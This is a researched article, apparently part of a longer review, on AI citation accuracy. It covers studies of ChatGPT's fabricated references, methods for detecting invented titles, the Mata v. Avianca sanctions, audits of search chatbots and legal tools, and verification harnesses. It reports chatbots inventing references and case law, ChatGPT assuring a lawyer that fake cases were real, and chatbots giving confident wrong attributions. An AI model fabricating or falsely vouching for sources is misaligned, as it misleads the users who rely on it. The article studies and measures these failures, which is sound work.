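A year later, in remarks that Willison (2023) republished, Ross Taylor said that a team of eight had done work for which other companies used about ten times as many people. Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* identifies him as the project's research lead. Taylor said the team was "overstretched and lost situational awareness", and released a base model, which had no training beyond pretraining, without checks on its output. They had hoped to learn what scientists would ask, and assumed that four disclaimers about hallucination would be enough. Taylor complained that journalists had tested the model outside its domain,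 but added that the team should have known better. His complaint does not excuse the invented references, because citing papers was one of Galactica's intended uses.

### ChatGPT's reference lists

ChatGPT was a general chatbot with no special tokens for citations, and students and researchers soon asked it for reading lists. William Walters, a librarian, and Esther Wilder, a sociologist, made one of the more careful counts of its citation errors in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023). They chose 42 topics typical of first-year papers at American colleges, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the health effects of e-cigarettes. In the first week of April 2023, they asked two versions of ChatGPT to write a short paper on each topic, with at least five scholarly sources. One version used GPT-3.5 and was free. The other used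 GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, and cost $20 a month.

The 84 papers cited 636 works. Walters and Wilder looked for each one in Google Scholar, library catalogues, publishers' websites and other databases. They counted a work as real if they found a match or near-match for both title and authors, so an article cited with the wrong journal name counted as real but with an error. Before declaring a work fabricated, they looked through the journal volume where it should have been.

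| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Works cited | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated | 55% | 18% |
| Real works cited with a substantive error | 43% of real works | 24% of real works |
| Real, with no substantive error | about 26% of all works | about 62% of all works |

The last row follows from the two above it. With GPT-3.5, 45% of the cited works existed and ChatGPT gave correct details for 57% of those, so the share of references that were both real and correct was 0.45 × 0.57 ≈ 0.26. With GPT-4 it was 0.82 × 0.76 ≈ 0.62. A student using the free version could therefore copy about one reference in four without introducing an error. Even that estimate is generous, because Walters and Wilder did not check whether each work supported the sentence that cited it, noting only that every work was at least broadly relevant to its topic.

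The errors are what one would expect from a system that predicts likely text. GPT-3.5 got the volume, issue or page numbers wrong in 34% of its citations to real articles and chapters, but got the title wrong for only 6% of real works. Nearly all the invented articles were attributed to journals that exist. Both models did worst on book chapters, and each fabricated 70% of the chapters it cited. One possible reason, which Walters and Wilder do not offer, is that a chapter citation has more details to get wrong, because it includes the chapter's title and authors as well as the book's title and often its editors. A web link did not indicate that a work was real, since GPT-3.5 attached links to 18% of its fabricated works and only 5% of its real ones.

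One of the GPT-3.5 papers included a caveat that its bibliography entries were samples and "not meant to represent actual sources". Five of the supposed literature reviews were written as original studies, with invented methods and results, and one by GPT-4 had made-up correlation coefficients.

Word prediction alone can reproduce references that are common in the training text. Walters and Wilder reasoned that it would get every reference wrong, so perhaps ChatGPT tried to recognize citations and copy them exactly, but this explanation seems unnecessary. The frequency of references in the training text would also explain why GPT-3.5 invented only 23% of the books it cited but 73% of the articles, since students' essay topics tend to have a few well-known books that many other works cite.

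### Why the rates varied

Walters and Wilder compared their results with six earlier studies, which had found that ChatGPT fabricated between 17% and 94% of its references. Across those studies, 51% of the 732 references did not exist. The 94% comes from a geography study by Day with only 18 references, 17 of which were fabricated. The 17% comes from a medical study by Athaluri and colleagues and applies to journal articles, but it may be as high as 23% if book chapters and websites are included.

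How often a chatbot fabricates citations depends on the subject and how specialized the question is. In *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, the economist Joy Buchanan summarizes a study in which GPT-4 made up a higher proportion of its references as the topics became more niche. She attributes this to GPT-4 having less training data on such topics. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* later looked for a similar effect in GPT-4o, using psychiatric disorders of differing familiarity.

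Agrawal and colleagues asked for five existing references on each of 200 computing topics, many of them narrow. By their count, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of the titles, compared with 18% of the works it cited in essays for Walters and Wilder. The two studies' figures for GPT-3.5 are much closer, at 59.6% and 55%. GPT-4 may have learned the standard works on many more subjects than GPT-3.5, which would have helped more with broad essay questions than with specialized ones. But the prompts also differed. Agrawal and colleagues demanded exactly five titles whether or not the model could produce five real ones, while Walters and Wilder let it choose works to suit an essay.

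The studies also defined failure differently. Agrawal and colleagues searched the web for the exact title and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Walters and Wilder accepted near-matches, so a real title with one word changed could be a fabrication in the first study and a minor error in the second. The error rate for real references also depends on which details are checked. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in one of the six earlier studies, found at least one mistake in 87% of ChatGPT's references to real medical works, about double the 43% that Walters and Wilder found for GPT-3.5. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues also checked the PubMed number, an identifier from the main index of medical research, and models are especially bad at recalling identifiers. Since 47% of all the references in that study did not exist, only about 7% were both real and entirely correct.

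The studies differ in several of these respects at once, so it is impossible to tell from them how much each one contributes. A "hallucination rate" for ChatGPT in 2023 means little without the topic, the request and the rule for counting. The evidence that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 is stronger, because Walters and Wilder, and separately Agrawal and colleagues, gave both models the same tasks.

Buchanan wrote that fake citations were "so easy to catch" that she thought ChatGPT would soon fix the problem.

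### Asking the model about its own references

Agrawal and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could catch fake references without outside help, rather than by the obvious method of looking them up. They were also interested in hallucination generally. They compared invented references to the fruit flies used in biology labs, because they are a simple case that is easy to study. Anyone can check whether a title exists.

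Their main method imitates a detective who interviews witnesses separately. If the detective asks each of them whether the suspect was holding a gun, they may all say yes. If he asks them to describe what the suspect was holding, people who did not see it will give different answers. For references, the method works as follows:

1. The model produces a title.
2. In three separate sessions, the researchers ask the same model who wrote it. No session contains the answers from the others.
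3. They show the model the author lists two at a time and ask how much they overlap, from 0 to 100%.
4. They average the results. A low score suggests that the title is invented.

If two sessions attribute a title to the same three people and a third session names someone else, the three pairs of answers overlap by 100%, 0% and 0%, so the title's average score is 33%. Users can choose the minimum score for accepting a title. A higher minimum removes more invented titles but also discards more real papers.

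Agrawal and colleagues compared this with asking directly whether the paper existed. They asked the direct question in three wordings, ten times each, and calculated the share of "yes" answers. To score the methods, they used Bing to determine which titles were real. Four computer scientists who checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand each agreed with Bing on at least 99.

With GPT-4, asking about authors gave a real title a higher score than an invented one about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best wording of the direct question did about equally well, at 89%. With ChatGPT and the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models, asking about authors worked better than asking directly. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model, but none of the methods was much use with the smaller Llama models.

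Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in a sense "know" (their quotation marks) when it is inventing a reference. They measured whether the model links a title to the same authors each time, which does not require any awareness of making things up. They trace part of the problem to how a model generates text, because ordinary generation does not use these links.

The method fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 produced the non-existent book *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The answers agreed because the model strongly associated the invented title with the real book. Two sessions out of three gave John Tukey as the author of the invented *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, which extends the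 title of his classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. This is a serious weakness because many invented titles combined existing ones. The method also flags some real titles as invented, when the model can recognize the title but has not retained its authors.

When asked directly whether a reference existed, models tended to say yes if it sounded plausible, such as a survey of a field that has none. Agrawal and colleagues describe their own methods as "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", since every reference needs a series of extra questions. They also acknowledge that if the only aim is to detect fakes, checking a publication index would be more accurate.

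### *Mata v. Avianca*

In 2023 a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real, which is the least reliable version of this test. His client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's side needed to show that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended that limit.

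The lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years of experience, but in state courts. His firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine". *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's account, includes Schwartz's prompts. He first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and it answered with general statements and no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law", to "show me specific holdings" and to "show me more cases", and Castel writes that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

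Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March. LoDuca checked its style but read none of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. When Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, Schwartz compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca submitted those.

The longest excerpt, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, looked like a judgment from a federal appeals court. It named real judges, though one sat on a different court. Its docket number and its place in the printed law reports each belonged to another case. The story changed partway through from a wrongful death to a passenger losing his seat because of overbooking. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

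*Varghese* also cited cases of its own, with three kinds of error. *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital* did not exist. The Supreme Court did decide a case called *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in 1996, but ChatGPT gave the wrong court, year and volume for it. *Begier v. IRS* was real and correctly cited, but it did not discuss the bankruptcy rule for which *Varghese* cited it. Of the genuine cases cited in the filing itself, Castel found only one that fully supported the point it was cited for and another that did so in part.

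At some point Schwartz typed "Is Varghese a real case" into ChatGPT, and also asked whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT replied that they were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. Agrawal and colleagues' results suggest that this was weak evidence, because he had a single answer to a direct question about a plausible-sounding title, whereas they had asked repeatedly and counted the answers. Walters and Wilder also cite several earlier reports that ChatGPT often stood by false references when users challenged it.

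It is unclear, however, whether the answer misled Schwartz. In an affidavit on 25 May, he attached screenshots of the exchange and wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which implied that he had asked before relying on the cases. On 6 June, he said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions in early May, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was fake. He had also looked for the full decision himself and failed to find it. This correctly suggested that the case did not exist, but he told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, because he could not imagine that ChatGPT would make up a case.

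Castel saw nothing wrong in principle with lawyers using a reliable AI tool. He objected that they had not checked its work, and above all that they had stood by the cases after Avianca and the court questioned them. If they had admitted the mistake in March, he wrote, the record would look quite different. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of what he had asked ChatGPT. On 22 June he ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. The firm arranged training on artificial intelligence and paid for wider access to its legal database. Castel had called the situation unprecedented, but similar cases soon followed.

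## Chatbots with web search and whether their sources supported them, 2023 to 2025

While Schwartz was relying on ChatGPT's memory, other chatbots had begun to look up their sources. Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat in February 2023, and the start-up Perplexity ran a similar service. Both answered from web pages with numbered links, as WebGPT had, but they reached millions of users. ChatGPT had no such links at the time, and OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT search until late 2024.

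Because the links came from search results, citing a real page that didn't support the claim became a more common error than inventing a source. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives the example of an answer about discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. The answer credited Webb with "the first direct image of an exoplanet", a planet outside the solar system, and linked to a NASA page. That page announces the first exoplanet that researchers confirmed using Webb, but astronomers had already photographed others. Readers would have had little reason to check a claim about a NASA telescope that linked to NASA.

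### The "according to" test

To count such errors, researchers needed a definition of support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement meets it if an ordinary reader would agree that the statement is true "according to this source".

Suppose the source is an encyclopedia paragraph that says George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, was released in November 1968. The statement "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out" counts as supported because a reader can work out his age from the dates, even though the paragraph does not mention it.

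Chatbots often write sentences that make sense only in context, such as "He was 25 years old". The rater uses the earlier conversation to rewrite the sentence so that it makes sense on its own, then checks that version against the source. If the rater cannot tell who "he" is, the rater fails the sentence without opening the source.

A sentence fails this standard if the source doesn't support every part of it, or if the wording is misleading or leaves out important context. But the standard doesn't require the source to be right, so GopherCite's answer about Red Bull and wings could pass.

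Even careful raters can disagree about whether a source supports a statement. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the statement refers to the cinema versions.

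### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues used this standard to define two measures for a whole answer:

**citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ sentences that need support**

**citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations**

A citation that supports its whole sentence counts towards precision. One that supports only part of the sentence also counts if no single citation supports the whole sentence but the citations together do. Without this exception, a chatbot would lose marks for combining two sources.

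Take an invented answer about George Harrison, with four sentences and five citations, A to E:

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968 and was the first solo album by a Beatle. | A has only the date. B has only the fact that it was the first. | Yes, by A and B together | A, B |
| Harrison was 25 at the time. | C has his date of birth and the album's release date. D is about a different guitarist. | Yes, by C | C |
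| He was the Beatles' lead guitarist and wrote most of their songs. | E confirms that he was lead guitarist but not that he wrote most of the songs. | No | None |
| He died in 2001. | No citation | No | None |

Citation recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. The last sentence is true, but it lowers recall because the reader has no source to check it against. It doesn't affect precision. Both measures are needed because a chatbot could get perfect precision by citing a source for only one easily supported sentence, or high recall by attaching hundreds of pages to every sentence.

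### The first audit of search-connected chatbots

Liu and colleagues audited four chatbots, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, between late February and late March 2023. They gave each one 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, debate topics, how-to searches and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. The team also submitted new questions from the ELI5 forum as soon as they appeared, so that the chatbots could not find and copy the replies. Thirty-four trained crowdworkers judged the answers. On a sample that three people judged independently, pairs of raters agreed more than 82% of the time.

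| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Average recall is 51.5%, but it rises to 65% without YouChat, which left most of its sentences unsupported. Precision depends less on a single product, since more than a quarter of citations did not support their sentences in every product except Bing Chat.

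Usefulness tended to fall as precision rose, with a correlation of −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this. Bing Chat's sentences were the closest to the wording of the pages it cited, which made them easy to support but not always relevant. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

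The correlation effectively rests on four data points, because the four products' averages are enough to reproduce it, and their usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3. It does not establish that the more helpful answers from any one product had worse citations. The ratings do support the conclusion that an answer's apparent helpfulness was no guide to whether its sources supported it. Crowdworkers rated usefulness before they checked the sources, and they gave the highest ratings to YouChat, whose citations supported only about one sentence in nine.

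The scoring was also strict. Liu and colleagues expected a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and a sentence with two claims failed if the sources supported only one. A more lenient rule would raise recall considerably. It would probably raise precision less, because precision covers only the pages the chatbot cited, although some of the failed citations did support part of their sentence.

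The results were poor even on simple queries, so the unusual ones cannot explain them. On Google searches that had a short answer in Wikipedia, recall was only 63.4% and precision 77.4%. Recall was 44.3% on the All Souls essay questions, for which the web seldom has a direct answer. The exact figures are for products from early 2023 and are weak evidence of how the same companies' chatbots performed later.

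### Using a model as the judge

Checking one answer took a crowdworker about four minutes, which made it expensive to test every new system. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the work with a benchmark, or standard test, called ALCE. Its judge is a language model trained on entailment, the relation between a passage and a statement that must be true if the passage is. The scoring has three steps:

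1. A program splits the answer into sentences and joins together all the passages that each sentence cites.
2. The judge reads the joined passages and the sentence, and outputs 1 if the passages entail the sentence and 0 if they do not. The average over all sentences is the citation recall.
3. For each citation in a supported sentence, the judge decides whether the passage is enough alone, and whether the other passages are enough without it. The citation gets no credit if it is not enough alone and the others do not need it. Citations in unsupported sentences get no credit either.

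In the Harrison example, the judge should reject D, because D does not give his age and C is enough without it. It should accept A and B, because removing either would leave part of the sentence unsupported. If the judge makes no mistakes, the scores are the same as before, 50% and 60%.

Gao and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human raters 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. One weakness is its lack of a category for partial support. If D had given Harrison's date of birth but not the album's release date, a human rater could have counted it as partial support, but the judge would still have rejected it because C was enough.

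Many of these mistakes cancel out when the scores are averaged. On the ELI5 questions, human raters put ChatGPT's citation recall at 50.8%, and the automatic score was 52.8%. ALCE can therefore rank systems fairly well, even though it is unreliable for judging any single citation.

The averages become less reliable when a developer also uses the judge to improve the system. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the automatic score rose 8.6 percentage points, from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human raters' scores rose only 4.6 points, from 74.7% to 79.3%. The selection had favoured some answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

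Gao and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of three sets. Given five retrieved passages, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% on the ambiguous factual questions, 51.1% on ELI5 and 20.5% on questions that required a list. GPT-4, the stronger model, scored lower on ELI5 with the same number of passages, at 44.0%.

ChatGPT also answered from memory, and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On ELI5, these answers contained more of the expected claims, 18.6% instead of 12.0%, but citation recall fell to 15.5%. ChatGPT often wrote something correct that did not resemble any of the retrieved passages, so the program had nothing suitable to attach.

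ALCE became the usual test for this work. The 2025 survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* found nine studies that had reused it and only one other benchmark that researchers had used more than once.

### Medical answers

Doctors' time costs more than crowdworkers', so the case for an automatic judge is stronger in medicine. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built one called SourceCheckup and published the results in *Nature Communications*. The preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), includes the instructions for each step:

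1. A model reads a medical text and writes a question that the text can answer.
2. The chatbot under test answers in two or three sentences, with a web address for every medical fact.
3. A model splits the answer into separate medical statements.
4. A model compares each statement with the cited source and records whether the support is there, with a reason.

In the preprint, the team tested five models on 1,200 questions. GPT-4, used as the judge, agreed with doctors 88% of the time. The main result was that a working link did not guarantee that the source supported the answer. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a later article on health misinformation, this was true even of models that retrieved sources before answering.

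Splitting the answers into statements avoids one problem with the 2023 audit, in which an unsupported fact counted against a supported one in the same sentence. The failure rate for whole answers can be much higher than the rate for statements from the same chatbot. If an answer contains five statements and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, only 59% of such answers will be fully supported.

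The design has other limits. Questions that a model writes from a reference text are probably tidier than those patients ask. Most of the chatbots had no search tool and supplied web addresses from memory, so their failures should be grouped with those of ChatGPT in early 2023. For search-connected chatbots, the relevant result is that of the GPT-4 version that used Bing. Since the judge and the doctors disagreed in 12% of cases, small differences between models mean little. The finding that retrieval leaves some statements unsupported is more secure, because Wu and colleagues also had doctors assess the results independently.

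In medicine, even a source that fully supports a claim may not be enough. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. An old study, or one of a different group of patients, could support a claim and still be a poor basis for treatment.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and its rival LexisNexis sold chatbots that retrieved material from their own legal databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that they could not later pick the ones that had produced errors.

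Eighty questions covered general legal research, including problems from the bar exam. Another 70 concerned law that varied between courts or had changed, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

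Legal experts on the team graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Both hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval.

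Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorized camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the state's supreme court had struck that law down. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had decided. When the team asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real opinion by another judge.

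The journal version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), traces the hallucinations to different parts of the two systems. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool more often found relevant material and then misread it, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. It also sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software was hiding citations to bad law but leaving in the claims that relied on them, which would make those claims harder to check.

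The companies had several objections. The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the team tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on how-to guides for lawyers. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters said the product was not intended for this use. A law firm's knowledge officer also found that the Westlaw tool correctly answered a question that Practical Law had got wrong. The criticism of the product choice was fair, and Thomson Reuters then gave the team access to the Westlaw tool. But the new test produced the 33% figure, about twice the rate for Lexis+ AI.

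Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, responded on a Thomson Reuters blog that internal tests had found about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". He suggested that the researchers had used kinds of questions the company rarely or never saw. Part of the gap between 90% and 42% may come from scoring, since another 25% of Westlaw's answers were incomplete rather than wrong. Dahn did not publish the company's questions or graded answers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of questions.

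The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions and also hallucinated often on general research questions, so the false premises do not explain the errors. *Hallucination-Free* acknowledges that its sample does not represent lawyers' everyday queries and that its percentages do not estimate the error rate in practice. Comparisons between the tools also call for caution because Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

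LexisNexis objected to the researchers' definition of hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the definition was broader than the company's, and that the company's promise concerned linked citations, which users could open and review. Magesh and colleagues answer that, under the narrow definition, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would be free of hallucinations. Pfeifer also said that the company had released an improved version in late April, after the tests. This makes the figures weaker evidence about later versions, but it does not justify the original advertising, because lawyers cite a case to support a point and the tools often cited cases that did not.

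### Attributing news articles

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes an easier test, run by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers gave chatbots an extract from a news article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. In February 2025 they tested eight chatbots on ten articles from each of 20 publishers, making 1,600 queries.

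The chatbots gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and xAI's Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, but expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to reply. Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free versions, but also gave more wrong answers because they declined less often.

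A publisher's contract with an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's search program to read its site and belonged to a group with an OpenAI partnership, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the ten extracts from the paper, and gave no link for it. In other cases, chatbots linked to copies on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original, so readers could still check the text but the publisher lost the visit.

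Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied to the researchers, and neither addressed the findings. OpenAI said it helped users discover publishers' work through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution" and had worked with partners on citation accuracy. Microsoft said it respected publishers' instructions about which pages its software could read.

The Tow Center acknowledges that few people use a chatbot to identify an extract, and that chance could have affected the results because it ran each query only once. The test also did not measure whether a source supported a claim, so the 60% is not a rate of unsupported citations. Some publishers had blocked some of the chatbots, which could explain a failure to find an article, but the chatbot could still have declined to answer instead of confidently giving a wrong one. Blocking also cannot explain all the failures, since half of the publishers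 allowed Google's Gemini to read their sites and it gave only one completely correct answer.

The broken links are the hardest finding to dismiss, because a link that doesn't work is an error however unusual the question. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken addresses, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Grok sometimes identified the right article but still made up the link. Search tools had not ended fabrication in these products, most likely because the models still wrote some addresses themselves instead of copying them from the search results.

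## How the software around the model produces and checks a citation, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot cannot invent a link if a program copies the address from the search results instead of having the model write it. In January 2025, a month before the Tow Center ran its test, Anthropic released a feature for developers that works this way. Developers had already tried telling the model how to cite and checking its draft afterwards.

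### Telling the model how to cite

The easiest part of a harness to change is the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. *Claude is hallucinating*, an early Anthropic guide for developers, gives advice on prompting Claude, the company's language model, which had no internet access at the time. Developers could give Claude explicit permission to say "I don't know". They could also ask a question twice and compare the answers, since invented details tend to vary. Agrawal and colleagues applied the same idea to references. The guide's most detailed advice was to ask first for word-for-word quotations from a document, and then for an answer based on them.

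According to Anthropic, Claude was less likely to invent something when a developer asked for quotations from a document relevant to a question than when the developer asked the question directly. With a document of cat statistics, for example, the developer could ask for quotations relevant to the average weight of a Russian Blue rather than for the weight itself. Anthropic gave no figures, and it warned that Claude was more likely to make up quotations when the document was shorter than about 300 words.

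A short program can also check a quotation. One of Anthropic's code examples finds the longest unbroken stretch of the quotation that appears in the document and divides that stretch's length by the quotation's length. A perfect copy scores 100%. Anthropic suggested accepting somewhat lower scores, because Claude sometimes added harmless clarifications, as in "he [Brian] asked her [Diana] to dinner".

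This score does not separate harmless changes from harmful ones. If the original reads "he asked her to dinner", the quotation about Brian and Diana scores only 29%, because the brackets break it into short pieces. If a medical paper reads "The drug did not reduce deaths in patients over 65" and the model leaves out "not", the quotation scores 74%. Requiring an exact match is safer, although it causes some false alarms.

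Anthropic also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that Claude receives at the start of every conversation in the company's own apps. For a time, if Claude cited particular articles, papers or books, the prompt required it to tell the user that it had no access to search or a database and "may hallucinate citations", so the user should check them. This warning already appears in the 12 July 2024 prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5, the oldest for that model in Anthropic's archive, *System Prompts*.

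The warning remained in the versions of 9 September, 22 October and 22 November. On 24 February 2025, Anthropic replaced it with a stricter rule in the instructions for Claude Sonnet 3.7. If a user asked about papers, books or articles on a niche topic, Claude was to explain what it knew about the topic but avoid citing particular works. The instructions for Claude Sonnet 4, dated 22 May 2025, contain neither the warning nor the stricter rule.

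The 2024 warning left any invented references in the answer for the reader to find. The 2025 rule was a form of abstention that Anthropic limited to niche topics, where models recall references worst, so it probably prevented some fabrications but also withheld some real references. The archive doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the rule, but the warning and the rule both presupposed that Claude could not search, and by May 2025 it could. The archive also has no measurements of how often Claude complied.

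### Checking a draft after the model has written it

A system can let the model write what it likes and then look for evidence. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, described a system from Google Research that does this with text from any model. The name stands for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision. In one of their examples, the draft says that a person's nose switches back and forth between nostrils, about every 45 minutes during sleep, to prevent a buildup of mucus. RARR handles it as follows:

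1. PaLM, a Google language model, writes questions about the points that need checking, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?" The researchers gave PaLM six worked examples, and ran this step three times per draft to get a wider range of questions.
2. A program sends each question to Google Search, retrieves five pages, cuts them into passages of four sentences and keeps the passage most relevant to the question.
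3. PaLM states the answer that the draft implies and the answer that the passage implies, and decides whether they agree. Here the passage gives an average of about two hours.
4. If they disagree, PaLM edits the draft to match the passage and changes as little else as possible. "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours". A program rejects the edit if it changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.
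5. The program chooses up to five passages that together cover the questions, and attaches them to the revised text as evidence.

The limits on editing are there because an editor could get perfect support by throwing the draft away and pasting in a web page, which naturally supports itself. Gao and colleagues therefore also scored how much of the original survived:

**preservation = 1 − (characters changed ÷ characters in the original)**

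The preservation score is zero if the edit changes what the text was meant to do. Gao and colleagues took the harmonic mean of preservation and the share of supported sentences, which stays low if either number is low. If an editor changes 20 characters of a 200-character draft and the evidence then supports 60% of its sentences, preservation is 0.9 and the combined score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72. The pasted web page scores zero. They report that RARR significantly improved support and kept much more of the original text than earlier editing systems did.

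In the nostril example, the cited passage does not fully support the corrected draft. The draft reads "When you sleep, you switch about every 2 hours", but the passage gives a general average and does not mention sleep. The question had left sleep out, so PaLM compared only the two numbers. This is one of the worked examples that the researchers wrote to show PaLM what a good correction looks like.

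RARR can also leave an unsupported claim in the text, because it edits only when PaLM finds a disagreement between the claim and a passage. For example, the claim about mucus stays if none of the passages discusses mucus. Gao and colleagues avoid the term "fact-checking" because the source itself may be wrong.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, trace many of the failures of systems like RARR to the questions those systems generate. For a draft about the dangers of the volcano Mount Rainier, one question was "How tall is Mount Rainier?", which was irrelevant to the draft. Their system, FIDES, splits the draft into single facts and searches for each one. It first rewrites the sentence "It is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes" to name Mount Rainier, because a search engine can't tell what "It" refers to. Rashkin and colleagues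 had asked human raters to rewrite sentences in the same way.

Yan and colleagues tested RARR and FIDES on Natural Questions, with GPT-3.5 writing and editing the drafts. An automatic judge scored how well the evidence supported each sentence, from 0 to 1. RARR's editing raised its score from 0.508 to 0.556. FIDES scored 0.665 before editing and 0.681 afterwards, so most of its advantage came from finding better evidence for the same kind of draft. On another question set, editing lowered the FIDES score slightly, from 0.801 to 0.799. Because the scoring was automatic, the small differences may not mean much, but the gap between the two systems' scores before editing is large.

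### Numbered passages

RARR searches for evidence that the model may never have seen. If the relevant documents are available beforehand, a system can give them to the model and have it cite the passages it uses.

Developers could already ask for this in a prompt, but it was hard to do reliably. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*, mentions a design that the programmer Matt Yeung had called "deterministic quoting" in April 2024, in which software copies each quotation from the document so that the model cannot alter it. Willison thought it a great idea but complicated to build. Anthropic's Citations feature, released in January 2025, did the difficult part for developers who used Claude through its API, the service that lets other companies' programs send text to the model. It works in three steps:

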